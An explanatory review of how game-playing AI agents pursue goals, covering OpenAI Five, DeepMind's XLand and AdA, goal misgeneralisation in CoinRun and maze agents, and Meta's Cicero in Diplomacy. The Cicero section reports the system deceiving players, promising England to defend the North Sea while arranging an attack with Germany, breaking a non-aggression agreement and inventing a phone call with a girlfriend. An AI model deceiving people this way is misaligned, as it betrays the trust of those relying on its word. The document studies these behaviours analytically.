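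The agent did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a strategy that worked once could work again. One team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all the human victories. ONE Esports, another gaming news site, describes the method this team used each time. Its players avoided group fights and attacked along separate lanes. They killed the agent's creeps before they reached the base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings. Once the agent's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and the agent was slow to defend it.

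Some winning teams avoided fights, but Alpha Red did not. This professional team from Thailand, the first to beat the agent in the trial, won a 45-minute game with 34 kills to 24.

The ten-win method exploited the agent's preference for fighting as a group, which is consistent with The Wire's account of the 2018 losses. An agent trying to win should protect its ancient above everything else, because losing it ends the game. But the agent could have defended slowly because it predicted badly. In self-play it mostly met opponents that also preferred large fights, so it probably had little experience of a team that refused them and went straight for the ancient. We don't know whether it defended the ancient well in other situations. If it did, that would be stronger evidence that it already had the knowledge it needed.

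The scripts may partly explain the agent's trouble with invisible heroes, since the network had no control over buying the items that reveal them. Brockman, however, thought the agent could still learn to handle invisibility.

Brockman also stressed that nobody found an easy exploit like those that defeat hand-written bots. The evidence mostly supports him. It took 459 games for anyone to beat OpenAI Five, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and most of the 115 players on winning teams held the game's highest rank. Even the teams that won at least once lost about three-quarters of their games.

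## XLand and AdA: agents given many goals in generated worlds

DeepMind's XLand agents played hundreds of thousands of different games and received a description of the goal in each one as an input. Researchers can therefore change an agent's goal without retraining it and watch whether its play changes. This wasn't possible with OpenAI Five, which had one game and one reward.

### Goals as logical conditions

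*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D environment with simulated physics. A program generates the terrain of each world and scatters coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over it. Up to three players walk around, see through a first-person camera and pick things up. Each player also has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

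A second program generates the goals. It builds them from relations that are either true or false, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". Relations joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. If a relation φ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, the reward in state s for goal g is:

r_g(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

Here φᵢⱼ is relation j of option i. The minimum is 1 only if every relation in the option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. Suppose the goal is "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". An agent that holds a purple sphere far from any yellow one, with no opponent in sight, earns 0. If the opponent walks into view, the agent earns 1 for every step the opponent stays in view.

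The agent receives this formula, the camera image and some information about what it is holding. Stooke and colleagues specify that the agent doesn't observe its reward or the other players' goals. It has to recognise from the image whether it has met its own goal.

XLand has about 200 relations. If each goal has three options with three relations each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. A world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), training used about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, where a task combines a world, a game and particular co-players.

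### Selecting tasks and raising generations

Most random tasks teach an agent little because they are too easy or too hard. Before using a task, DeepMind's system had both the agent and a policy that acts at random play it ten times. It kept the task only if the random policy did badly and the agent reliably beat it but rarely scored high. One possible setting requires the agent to score at least 2 more than the random policy in all ten games and never score above 450.

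DeepMind trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. When one agent matched or beat another at every difficulty level DeepMind compared, DeepMind replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. The network updates therefore favoured reward on the current tasks, while the replacements favoured agents that did reasonably well on many tasks over specialists.

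Agents were trained in five generations, and each new one began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations earned a different reward, |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, which is nonzero only when the goal changes from unmet to met or back again. An agent that has met its goal must undo it to earn more. Under the ordinary reward, an agent already in a rewarded state risks losing reward by touching anything, so it explores less. Agents trained from scratch without task selection or this different reward learned nothing useful.

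The later generations received the ordinary reward, but the final agent descends from agents that DeepMind rewarded for changing things, and it may have inherited some of their habits.

### Games outside the training set

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-players. It earned some reward in 95% of these tasks, and the rest were impossible even for a human. This is a weak test, since a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The researchers also scored the agent against the best mixture of their own trained agents rather than against perfect play, so scores could exceed 100%. Its median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on nine-tenths of the games.

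The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand. In one, the agent earns reward while a sphere is neither in its hands nor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the game. Both agents pursued the goal they were given, but the fifth-generation agent did so much more effectively.

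The final agent failed at other hand-made tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and stayed there, although it could have built a ramp across. Its training worlds had no inescapable places. The agent may have fallen in because it habitually walked towards its target, or because its plan relied on a false prediction that it could climb out.

In another task, the agent had to get a co-player onto a certain floor. The co-player always followed the agent, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never discovered this. After 100 million more training steps on that task alone, which took about half an hour, it learned to lead the co-player to the floor. Across a range of hand-made tasks, this extra training raised the agent's reward from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, while a new network given the same training reached 9%. The agent already had many of the skills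 it needed, but often required further updates to learn to use them.

### Changing the goal mid-game

Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through the game in 500 simple test tasks. They compared its score on the new goal with the score it got when its memory was reset, as though a new game had begun. The scores were almost identical, although the agent had never seen a goal change during training.

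This is good evidence that the agent was not attached to the earlier goal. It also shows that the agent uses the formula throughout the game and doesn't just settle on a plan at the start. The test was easy in other respects, because each goal contained only one relation and the co-player stood still.

DeepMind also built the network to compare the options in a goal. For each option, the network predicts the return from pursuing that option alone, and it shifts its attention to an option whose predicted return is higher than its estimate for the whole goal. In one game, the agent picked up a black pyramid and looked for a way to an orange floor, because placing the pyramid there would meet its goal. Then it saw a yellow sphere. Its predicted return for another option, putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere, rose sharply, and it did that instead.

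The agent therefore uses predicted returns to choose what to pursue, but its designers built in the step that compares them, as AlphaZero's designers did. Predicting the total return for each option also doesn't require working out the steps that lead to it.

### Trial and error, and recognising success

In another game, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked again and stopped. In a third game, the agent's target was on a platform with no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it.

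To stop at the right moment, the agent had to recognise success without seeing its reward. Stooke and colleagues looked for signs of this in activations from 30,000 games. They fitted a two-dimensional map that placed similar activations close together, and counted a fact about the game as represented if position on the map predicted it with at least 80% accuracy, averaged over cases where it was true and cases where it was false. By this criterion, the activations represented whether the agent was in a rewarded state, but not the state of all the relations in its goal, which included those in options it might not be pursuing.

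The result is less surprising because DeepMind trained the network to predict which relations in its goal were currently true. DeepMind also didn't alter the activations, so it did not show that this representation makes the agent stop. The agent receives reward exactly when its goal is met, so the same activity could represent either the reward or the met goal.

### AdA: learning across repeated attempts

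The XLand agent had one attempt at each task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA to improve over several attempts at the same task. They also added rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. The agent often can't see some or all of the rules and has to discover them.

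During training, AdA had one to six trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between trials, but AdA kept its memory. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout, so any improvement between trials had to come from what it remembered. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because training on many tasks teaches the network how to learn new ones. AdA observed its goal, any visible rules, the number of trials left and, unlike the earlier XLand agent, its latest reward.

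The most effective curriculum kept an archive of 1,000 tasks that AdA was likely to learn from. It ranked them by the average size of this prediction error in the last trial:

|r + γv′ − v|

Here v is the return AdA predicted at one step, r is the reward it then received, v′ is its prediction at the next step and γ is the discount factor. If AdA predicted 3, received 1 and then predicted 4, the error would be about 2. A task AdA has mastered produces small errors and drops out of the archive. The curriculum excluded earlier trials because large errors there may only mean AdA was still exploring.

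AdA's score improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Larger networks did better, especially with more trials, and so did networks with longer memories. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped. Variety mattered too. When tasks were set only in an empty room, performance fell once the main part of the network exceeded 42 million parameters. This fits the suggestion in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours general strategies over local skills, though AdA's general strategy need not involve reasoning about reward.

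Bauer and colleagues also recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-made tasks after practising on 23 others. AdA's median score rose with the number of trials at least as fast as the players' did. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the players reported lag. People solved a task that required using a third object as a tool to push two fragile objects together, and AdA did not. Tasks that require such a tool are extremely rare in XLand.

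### One task through its trials

In the task "Wrong Pair Disappears", the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one at first. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right objects come together, and another destroys objects that the player needs.

In its early trials, AdA tries different combinations. If it triggers the wrong rule, the objects vanish and it can't finish that trial. The next trial restores the objects, and AdA keeps its memory of what happened. Once it has made a black cube, it collects the right objects more directly in later trials. With eight trials, its final score is close to that of a version DeepMind trained further on the test tasks.

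AdA earns reward for as long as it holds the cube, so it earns more by picking the cube up sooner. Suppose a trial lasts 40 seconds, or 300 steps. Picking up the cube after 30 seconds earns reward for 75 steps, while picking it up after 10 seconds earns reward for 225.

### Are these only exploration heuristics?

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may fall back on trial and error when it can't work out a solution. If so, a simple rule of moving things around until the goal is met and then stopping would explain much of its behaviour. This rule requires the agent to recognise success, but not to predict what its actions will do. It would also explain why the agent fails when it has to build several ramps, since random rearrangement rarely produces them all.

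AdA's first trials are also consistent with a heuristic. Suppose a safe choice earns 50 in every trial, while an untested one has a 20% chance of earning 100 in every trial and an 80% chance of always earning 0. With one trial, the safe choice is better because it earns 50, while the untested one earns 20 on average. With eight trials, testing the other choice first and switching to the safe one if it fails earns 440 on average, compared with 400 for always playing safe. A reward maximizer should therefore sometimes explore more when it has more trials.

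Bauer and colleagues found no sign of this. AdA's scores in the first trial were almost the same whether it had one trial or eight. They note that XLand's tasks may not reward extra exploration, and that their training may have discouraged it by discounting later rewards. How long AdA kept improving depended on how it had trained. It stopped improving after 13 trials, but a version trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept improving for more than 30 minutes.

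But blind trial and error doesn't explain AdA's later trials, in which it uses what it found earlier. Training also included dead-end rules, so agents that triggered everything in reach did worse. AdA also solved a task with eight objects and five visible rules, some of which it had to trigger more than once. In its training tasks, the chains leading to the goal had at most four rules. Random combinations would be very unlikely to solve the eight-object task.

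Exploration heuristics probably explain how these agents find solutions they can't foresee, but not how AdA reuses those solutions. The heuristics are less tied to a specific context than the OpenAI Five heroes' early habit of avoiding Roshan. They work for many goals, and the agents usually stop using them once the goal is met. They fail mainly in situations that XLand's training worlds didn't prepare the agents for, such as the chasm.

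### What a supplied goal changes

The XLand agent is good at making the formulas it is given true. This is strong evidence that it pursues goals flexibly, but weak evidence that it has a fixed objective of its own. Similarly, a taxi driver's ability to reach any address in a city is weak evidence of where the driver would like to go.

The agent's behaviour in XLand could be explained by a fixed objective of satisfying whatever formula it receives, or by a general skill with no further objective. Under the first explanation, the agent would count as a unified reward maximizer, because satisfying the formula is also what it was trained to do for reward. The two explanations would predict different behaviour if the agent could influence which formula it received, since an agent with the fixed objective should prefer easy formulas, but XLand doesn't offer that choice.

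A network trained on goals this varied is less likely to have learned a proxy than one trained on a single fixed goal. XLand's formulas are still more limited than the ordinary language people use to instruct language models. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* warns against thinking of the formulas as language at all, because the network's design ties it so closely to the goals it receives.

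Later work also emphasizes variety. The 2025 thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* argues that training agents on a continuing supply of new challenges helps them cope with unfamiliar tasks. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) defines open-ended reinforcement learning partly by the lack of a predefined final objective.

Several recent projects use XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified version of XLand on a flat grid. In one of them, *ARM-FM* (2025), an agent trained on two tasks solved a new task that combined them. The paper presents this as evidence that the agent understands the tasks' structure, but the agent may simply have performed two learned skills in sequence.

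*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains agents on goals they set themselves, then tests them on goals from the benchmark. The reward for success falls from 1 towards 0.1 as time passes, so finishing after a quarter of the allowed steps earns 0.775 and finishing after three-quarters earns 0.325. Each attempt starts from the same position, so the agent can use what it learned in earlier attempts. This design could show whether an agent can learn to explore well without first training on goals that people chose.

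In XLand-MiniGrid, too, the agent isn't told its goal. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent must work out the task from the objects it sees and the effects of its actions, and that it earns a reward if it succeeds. An agent that learns a new task there can't be following a formula it was given. It may be using reward to identify the task, but that doesn't mean it values reward for its own sake.

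AdA would allow a more direct test because it observes both a formula for its goal and its latest reward. Without training it further, researchers could give it the formula for one goal and reward it for another. If it kept pursuing the goal in the formula, that would be evidence against reward-seeking. If it switched to the rewarded goal, it might be seeking reward, or it might be treating reward as better evidence of its task than the formula.

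## Maze and platform agents: which goal was learned

Researchers have tested simpler agents in small levels that separate the reward from a place, colour or shape that always accompanied it in training. Tests of the large systems rarely did this.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the game and earns a reward of 10, the only reward available. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random spot, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

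An agent that ignores the coin will often collect it anyway, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate predicts, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

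As in Turner's red-object example, getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward in training, and moving right seems to have been easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin much more often in the test, and more randomisation increased this further. In the randomised levels, an agent that always moved right would sometimes have missed its reward.

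PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, and in CoinRun the two learned different proxies. On 950 images from the game, the value function predicted the highest return at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent walked through the wall each of the 114 times it got there, although the predicted return was highest just before the wall. An agent that chose its actions by those predictions would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The policy doesn't use the value function during play, so the agent could have relied on other predictions, but a habit of moving right is a simpler explanation.

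### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in mazes where a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner. As the region grew, the agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but they still relied on the corner until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, changing 2% of the levels made a big difference. An agent can be directly penalised for running past a coin in the middle of a level, whereas a mouse that heads for the corner is still rewarded when the cheese is near it.

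In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random location. The agent was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Neither choice is clearly wrong, because the training reward was always both yellow and a line, so the agent had no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

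A fourth game rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still gathered all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. The agent could open chests, so it did not lack the skill to earn the reward. The trips towards the display also suggest that it was responding to the look of a key and had not learned what keys were for.

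### A partner that leads the wrong way

None of these agents received its reward as an input, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that observed its past rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed from game to game. It earned positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, the world sometimes contained a partner that visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order, though following itself earned no reward.

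Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a very bad order. The agent kept following it despite repeated negative rewards, and did far worse than a random policy. It could have noticed the negative rewards, stopped following the partner and looked for the right order itself.

This is good evidence that the agent was not flexibly pursuing the reward signal, but weaker evidence that it valued following for its own sake. No partner had misled it in training, so it may have had no practice at treating negative reward as a sign of a bad partner. But the rewards that could have corrected any belief that the partner was reliable were available to it throughout the game.

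Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation because the agent could still navigate. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. The two failures may need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that plans with a better model of its world should make fewer blunders but might pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

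Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. The agent must perform some unintended task well in the new setting while remaining capable of the intended one, but it need not represent a goal internally. They caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how often it happens, though they found the anti-expert case in an existing agent. They also varied the coin's position in CoinRun, which prevented the failure there too.

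### Inside the cheese network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. During this agent's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a fork.

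The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Always predicting "cheese" is therefore right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these three variables was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most for prediction. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than one percentage point.

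An agent with both the cheese and the corner as goals might reasonably skip cheese that was many steps away. That trade-off would be a single objective, though not the training reward, which came only from the cheese. Any effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way, because the agent can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, which would make it a heuristic that depends on context. They are confident that the number of steps affects the choice but more cautious about straight-line distance, so this evidence against a single trade-off is modest.

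About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of activations, each 16 by 16. In eleven of these grids, high values mark the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven grids with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence the agent's choices, mostly through the cheese's location.

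The researchers could also steer the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 activations. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all eleven grids, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

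In a second kind of edit, Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it moved. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the agent more likely to head there, and the two edits also worked when combined. But adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it seek the corner less.

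In most of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the cheese difference had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The edit may therefore have changed where the network detected cheese, not how strongly it preferred cheese. Either way, the agent had separable tendencies to go to the cheese and to the corner, and the tendency to go to the corner persisted where it earned no reward, much like the preference for safe play in Leela's network.

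### Scoring choices between unfamiliar objects

The agents so far each faced one or two choices that researchers had picked in advance. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured agents' preferences over many objects at once. Its agents move through 8-by-8 mazes towards a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1 and ends the game, and each step that doesn't reach it gives -0.1. Each game lasts at most 200 steps.

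The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. They used two stages partly because developers train language models in several stages.

Each test maze contained two objects. The tests added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair, and Brown and Young counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

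They summarised each agent's choices with the Elo system, which also rates chess players. Every object gets a score V, and the chance that the agent picks A over B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Suppose a red cross scores 360, a black cross 240 and a red ring 120. A gap of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1, so the agent should pick the red cross over the black cross 67% of the time, and the black cross over the red ring 67% of the time. The red cross and the red ring are 240 points apart, so the odds multiply to about 4 to 1, and the agent should pick the red cross 80% of the time. Under this scoring, the first two rates determine the third. If the agent's preferences ran in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores could fit them.

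The system also treats reaching nothing as a competitor, with a score of 0. If an agent reaches A in 60 games, B in 20 and neither in 20, the system counts A as beating B 75% of the time, A as beating "nothing" 75% of the time, and B as tying with "nothing". The agent tends not to pursue an object with a negative score.

To test the scores, Brown and Young fitted them to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over all 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It excludes pairs in which the agent's choices split more evenly than 55 to 45.

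### How earlier goals persist

To see what drove the choices, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape tended to matter more than colour, with some exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

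In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent usually followed colour rather than shape. The two studies used different networks and objects, and a thin line may be harder to recognise by shape than a cross, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will learn.

Agents kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new one developed less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

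Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It gives each colour and shape a hidden value, adds the two values to get an object's value, and simulates how training changes them. In a simplified version, all features learn equally fast, every value starts at 0, and training continues until the goal object is worth 1. Each of the goal's two features then gains half of whatever the goal still lacks:

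| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the red diamond is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Red and diamond then gain 0.25 each to make up the remaining 0.5. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the cross and the diamond. If the goals had no feature in common, such as a red cross and a black diamond, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order. Brown and Young's agents broadly matched this pattern, and order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

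In the full model, features can be learned at different speeds and can influence each other. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Its average error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a guess that gives every outcome equal probability. A version based only on the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage matters. But a version without the order of the stages reached 0.153, almost matching the full model. Order can change an individual agent's preferences a lot, but it explains little of the variation across the whole set.

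Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one kind of network and one algorithm. The many similar training sequences partly make up for not repeating the runs, but the results may not hold for other networks or games.

### Coherent choices without the rewarded objective

An agent can make coherent choices even if its training reward is not the objective that best describes them. The CoinRun agent reliably went right, and it earned less reward whenever that meant missing the coin. The scores in Brown and Young's study are evidence of coherence on a larger scale, but less direct evidence of a wrong objective, because most of the 276 pairs do not include the object that the agent trained on. The training reward gives no reason to prefer either object in those mazes, so a preference for one shows how the agent generalizes from its training, not that it made a mistake.

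These scores also measure only a limited kind of coherence. Each score pools choices from many random mazes, so it hides any effect of distance, which mattered in the cheese network. An agent that always went to the nearest object would split its choices about evenly, and the accuracy figure would exclude its pairs as near-ties. No test required an agent to give up one object now for a better one later, or to stop pursuing an object that no longer gave reward.

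A simple heuristic could pass the same test. Suppose a network responds to each colour and shape with a certain strength, adds up the strengths for each object, and heads for the object with the larger total. Its choices would fit a single ranking because any set of totals can be put in order. The network would not need to compare outcomes or represent a goal beyond these responses.

Brown and Young's figures fit this description fairly well. Giving each agent a separate score for each of the 24 objects reduced the error from 0.368 to 0.092. Giving it only ten values, one for each colour and shape, and adding them reduced the error to 0.125, which is 88% of that improvement. Most of what the scores capture could therefore come from separate responses to colour and shape. A planner that valued objects by their features would produce the same totals, so we cannot tell the two apart from the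 choices alone.

Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal-directed behaviour has a similar limit. It compares whether a path through a grid is better explained by an agent heading for some square or by a simple rule that picks each move from what lies directly ahead. The researchers scripted paths to imitate their maze agents, and when the path led to the goal's old location, the test favoured the first explanation by a factor of millions. But the simple rule uses only one cell, so it cannot express a habit such as "go to the top-right corner". The test therefore counts that habit as pursuit of a goal, whether or not the agent predicts anything about where its moves will lead.

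## Language models that play games

Researchers could only infer the maze agents' goals from where the agents went. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can receive its goal as a written instruction and write out its plans. This makes its play easier to follow, but the source of any coherence is harder to identify, because it may be reward, the instruction, the human text the model learned from, or the scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model's memory, tools and view of the game.

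Some systems combine a language model with a separate planner that picks the moves. More often, developers prompt a general-purpose model to play. A few researchers train language models on games with reinforcement learning.

### Cicero: a planner that writes messages

Meta's Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their moves at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that chooses Cicero's moves and a language model that writes its messages.

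The planner starts by predicting what the other players will do. It assumes that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

u(πᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here u is the expected value of the policy, and τᵢ is an imitation policy that predicts human moves from the board and the conversation so far. The KL divergence penalises departures from human play, much as it did in AlphaStar's training. The planner predicts that a player will do what people usually do when λ is large, and whatever has the highest expected value when λ is small.

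Cicero then picks its own action a, the one with the highest value of:

u(a) + λ · log τ(a)

For this step, λ is only 0.003. Suppose that, after the same conversation, people in Cicero's position would play move A 50% of the time and move B 1% of the time. The logarithms differ by about 3.9, so the second term favours A by about 0.012. Cicero will play B if it estimates that B's value is more than about 0.012 higher than A's. It therefore comes close to simply maximizing its value function.

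Cicero learned the value function through self-play, again with a penalty for departing from human play. Self-play can in principle find a policy that no opponent beats on average in a two-player zero-sum game, but when players need allies, it may settle on conventions that human players don't share. An earlier self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several humans.

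The language model then takes the planned moves for Cicero and its correspondent and writes a message that fits them. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, the message might ask for support there. The model learned to do this from 40,408 human games, after another model had labelled the messages with the moves they implied. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan, or would lower Cicero's expected value, for example by warning a player whom Cicero is about to attack.

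In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Its language model was trained only to write what a person with a given plan would write, so these results did not require the language model to try to win. Cicero's coherence comes mainly from its planner, just as AlphaZero's comes mainly from its search.

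### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", because it bases its messages on the moves it intends to make. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagree in *AI Deception*, based on the game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England it would defend the North Sea. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia.

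Cicero can make an honest promise and then break it because its planner recalculates after every message. In the formula for choosing a move, only the second term favours keeping a promise as such, because people who promise a move usually make it. If A is the promised move in the example above, a gain of just over 0.012 is enough for Cicero to break its promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, so it could not weigh the damage a betrayal would do to a long alliance.

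In the North Sea case, Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England, so, as Park and colleagues point out, a change of plan doesn't explain the reassurance. But the planner may not have chosen the lie, because the language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan, and the filter for such messages caught only 65% of them in a small test. Park and colleagues count systematic false messages as deception whether or not the system has beliefs and goals.

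After a ten-minute outage, Cicero sent another false message, telling a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have increased the player's trust. But the planner plans only moves, so the message most likely came from the language model imitating human chat rather than from any strategy.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero and human players broke commitments. They ran 24 games in which the human players knew that some opponents were bots, and Cicero won 20. An automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of human messages to Cicero and 1.5% of human messages to other humans. Only about half of the cases the detector flagged in a test were real, but its results give no sign that Cicero broke its word more often than people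 did. The players still marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other humans' messages.

Talking apparently did little to help Cicero win. When copies of Cicero played one another, the best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. When Cicero tried to persuade humans, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, about half as often as people did with each other.

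### Pokémon from a prompt

A prompted model has no separate planner trained on the game. In *Voyager* (2023), an early example, Wang, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 play Minecraft. The model proposed its own tasks, wrote programs to do them, and saved the working programs in a library for reuse. Its parameters never changed, so the library held whatever it had learned.

In March 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. In this game, the player explores a large world, trains creatures to fight, and eventually becomes champion. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model took 813 hours to finish the game while Zhang kept improving the scaffold, and 406.5 hours in a second run with a fixed scaffold. The second run also used a newer version of the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scaffold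 alone.

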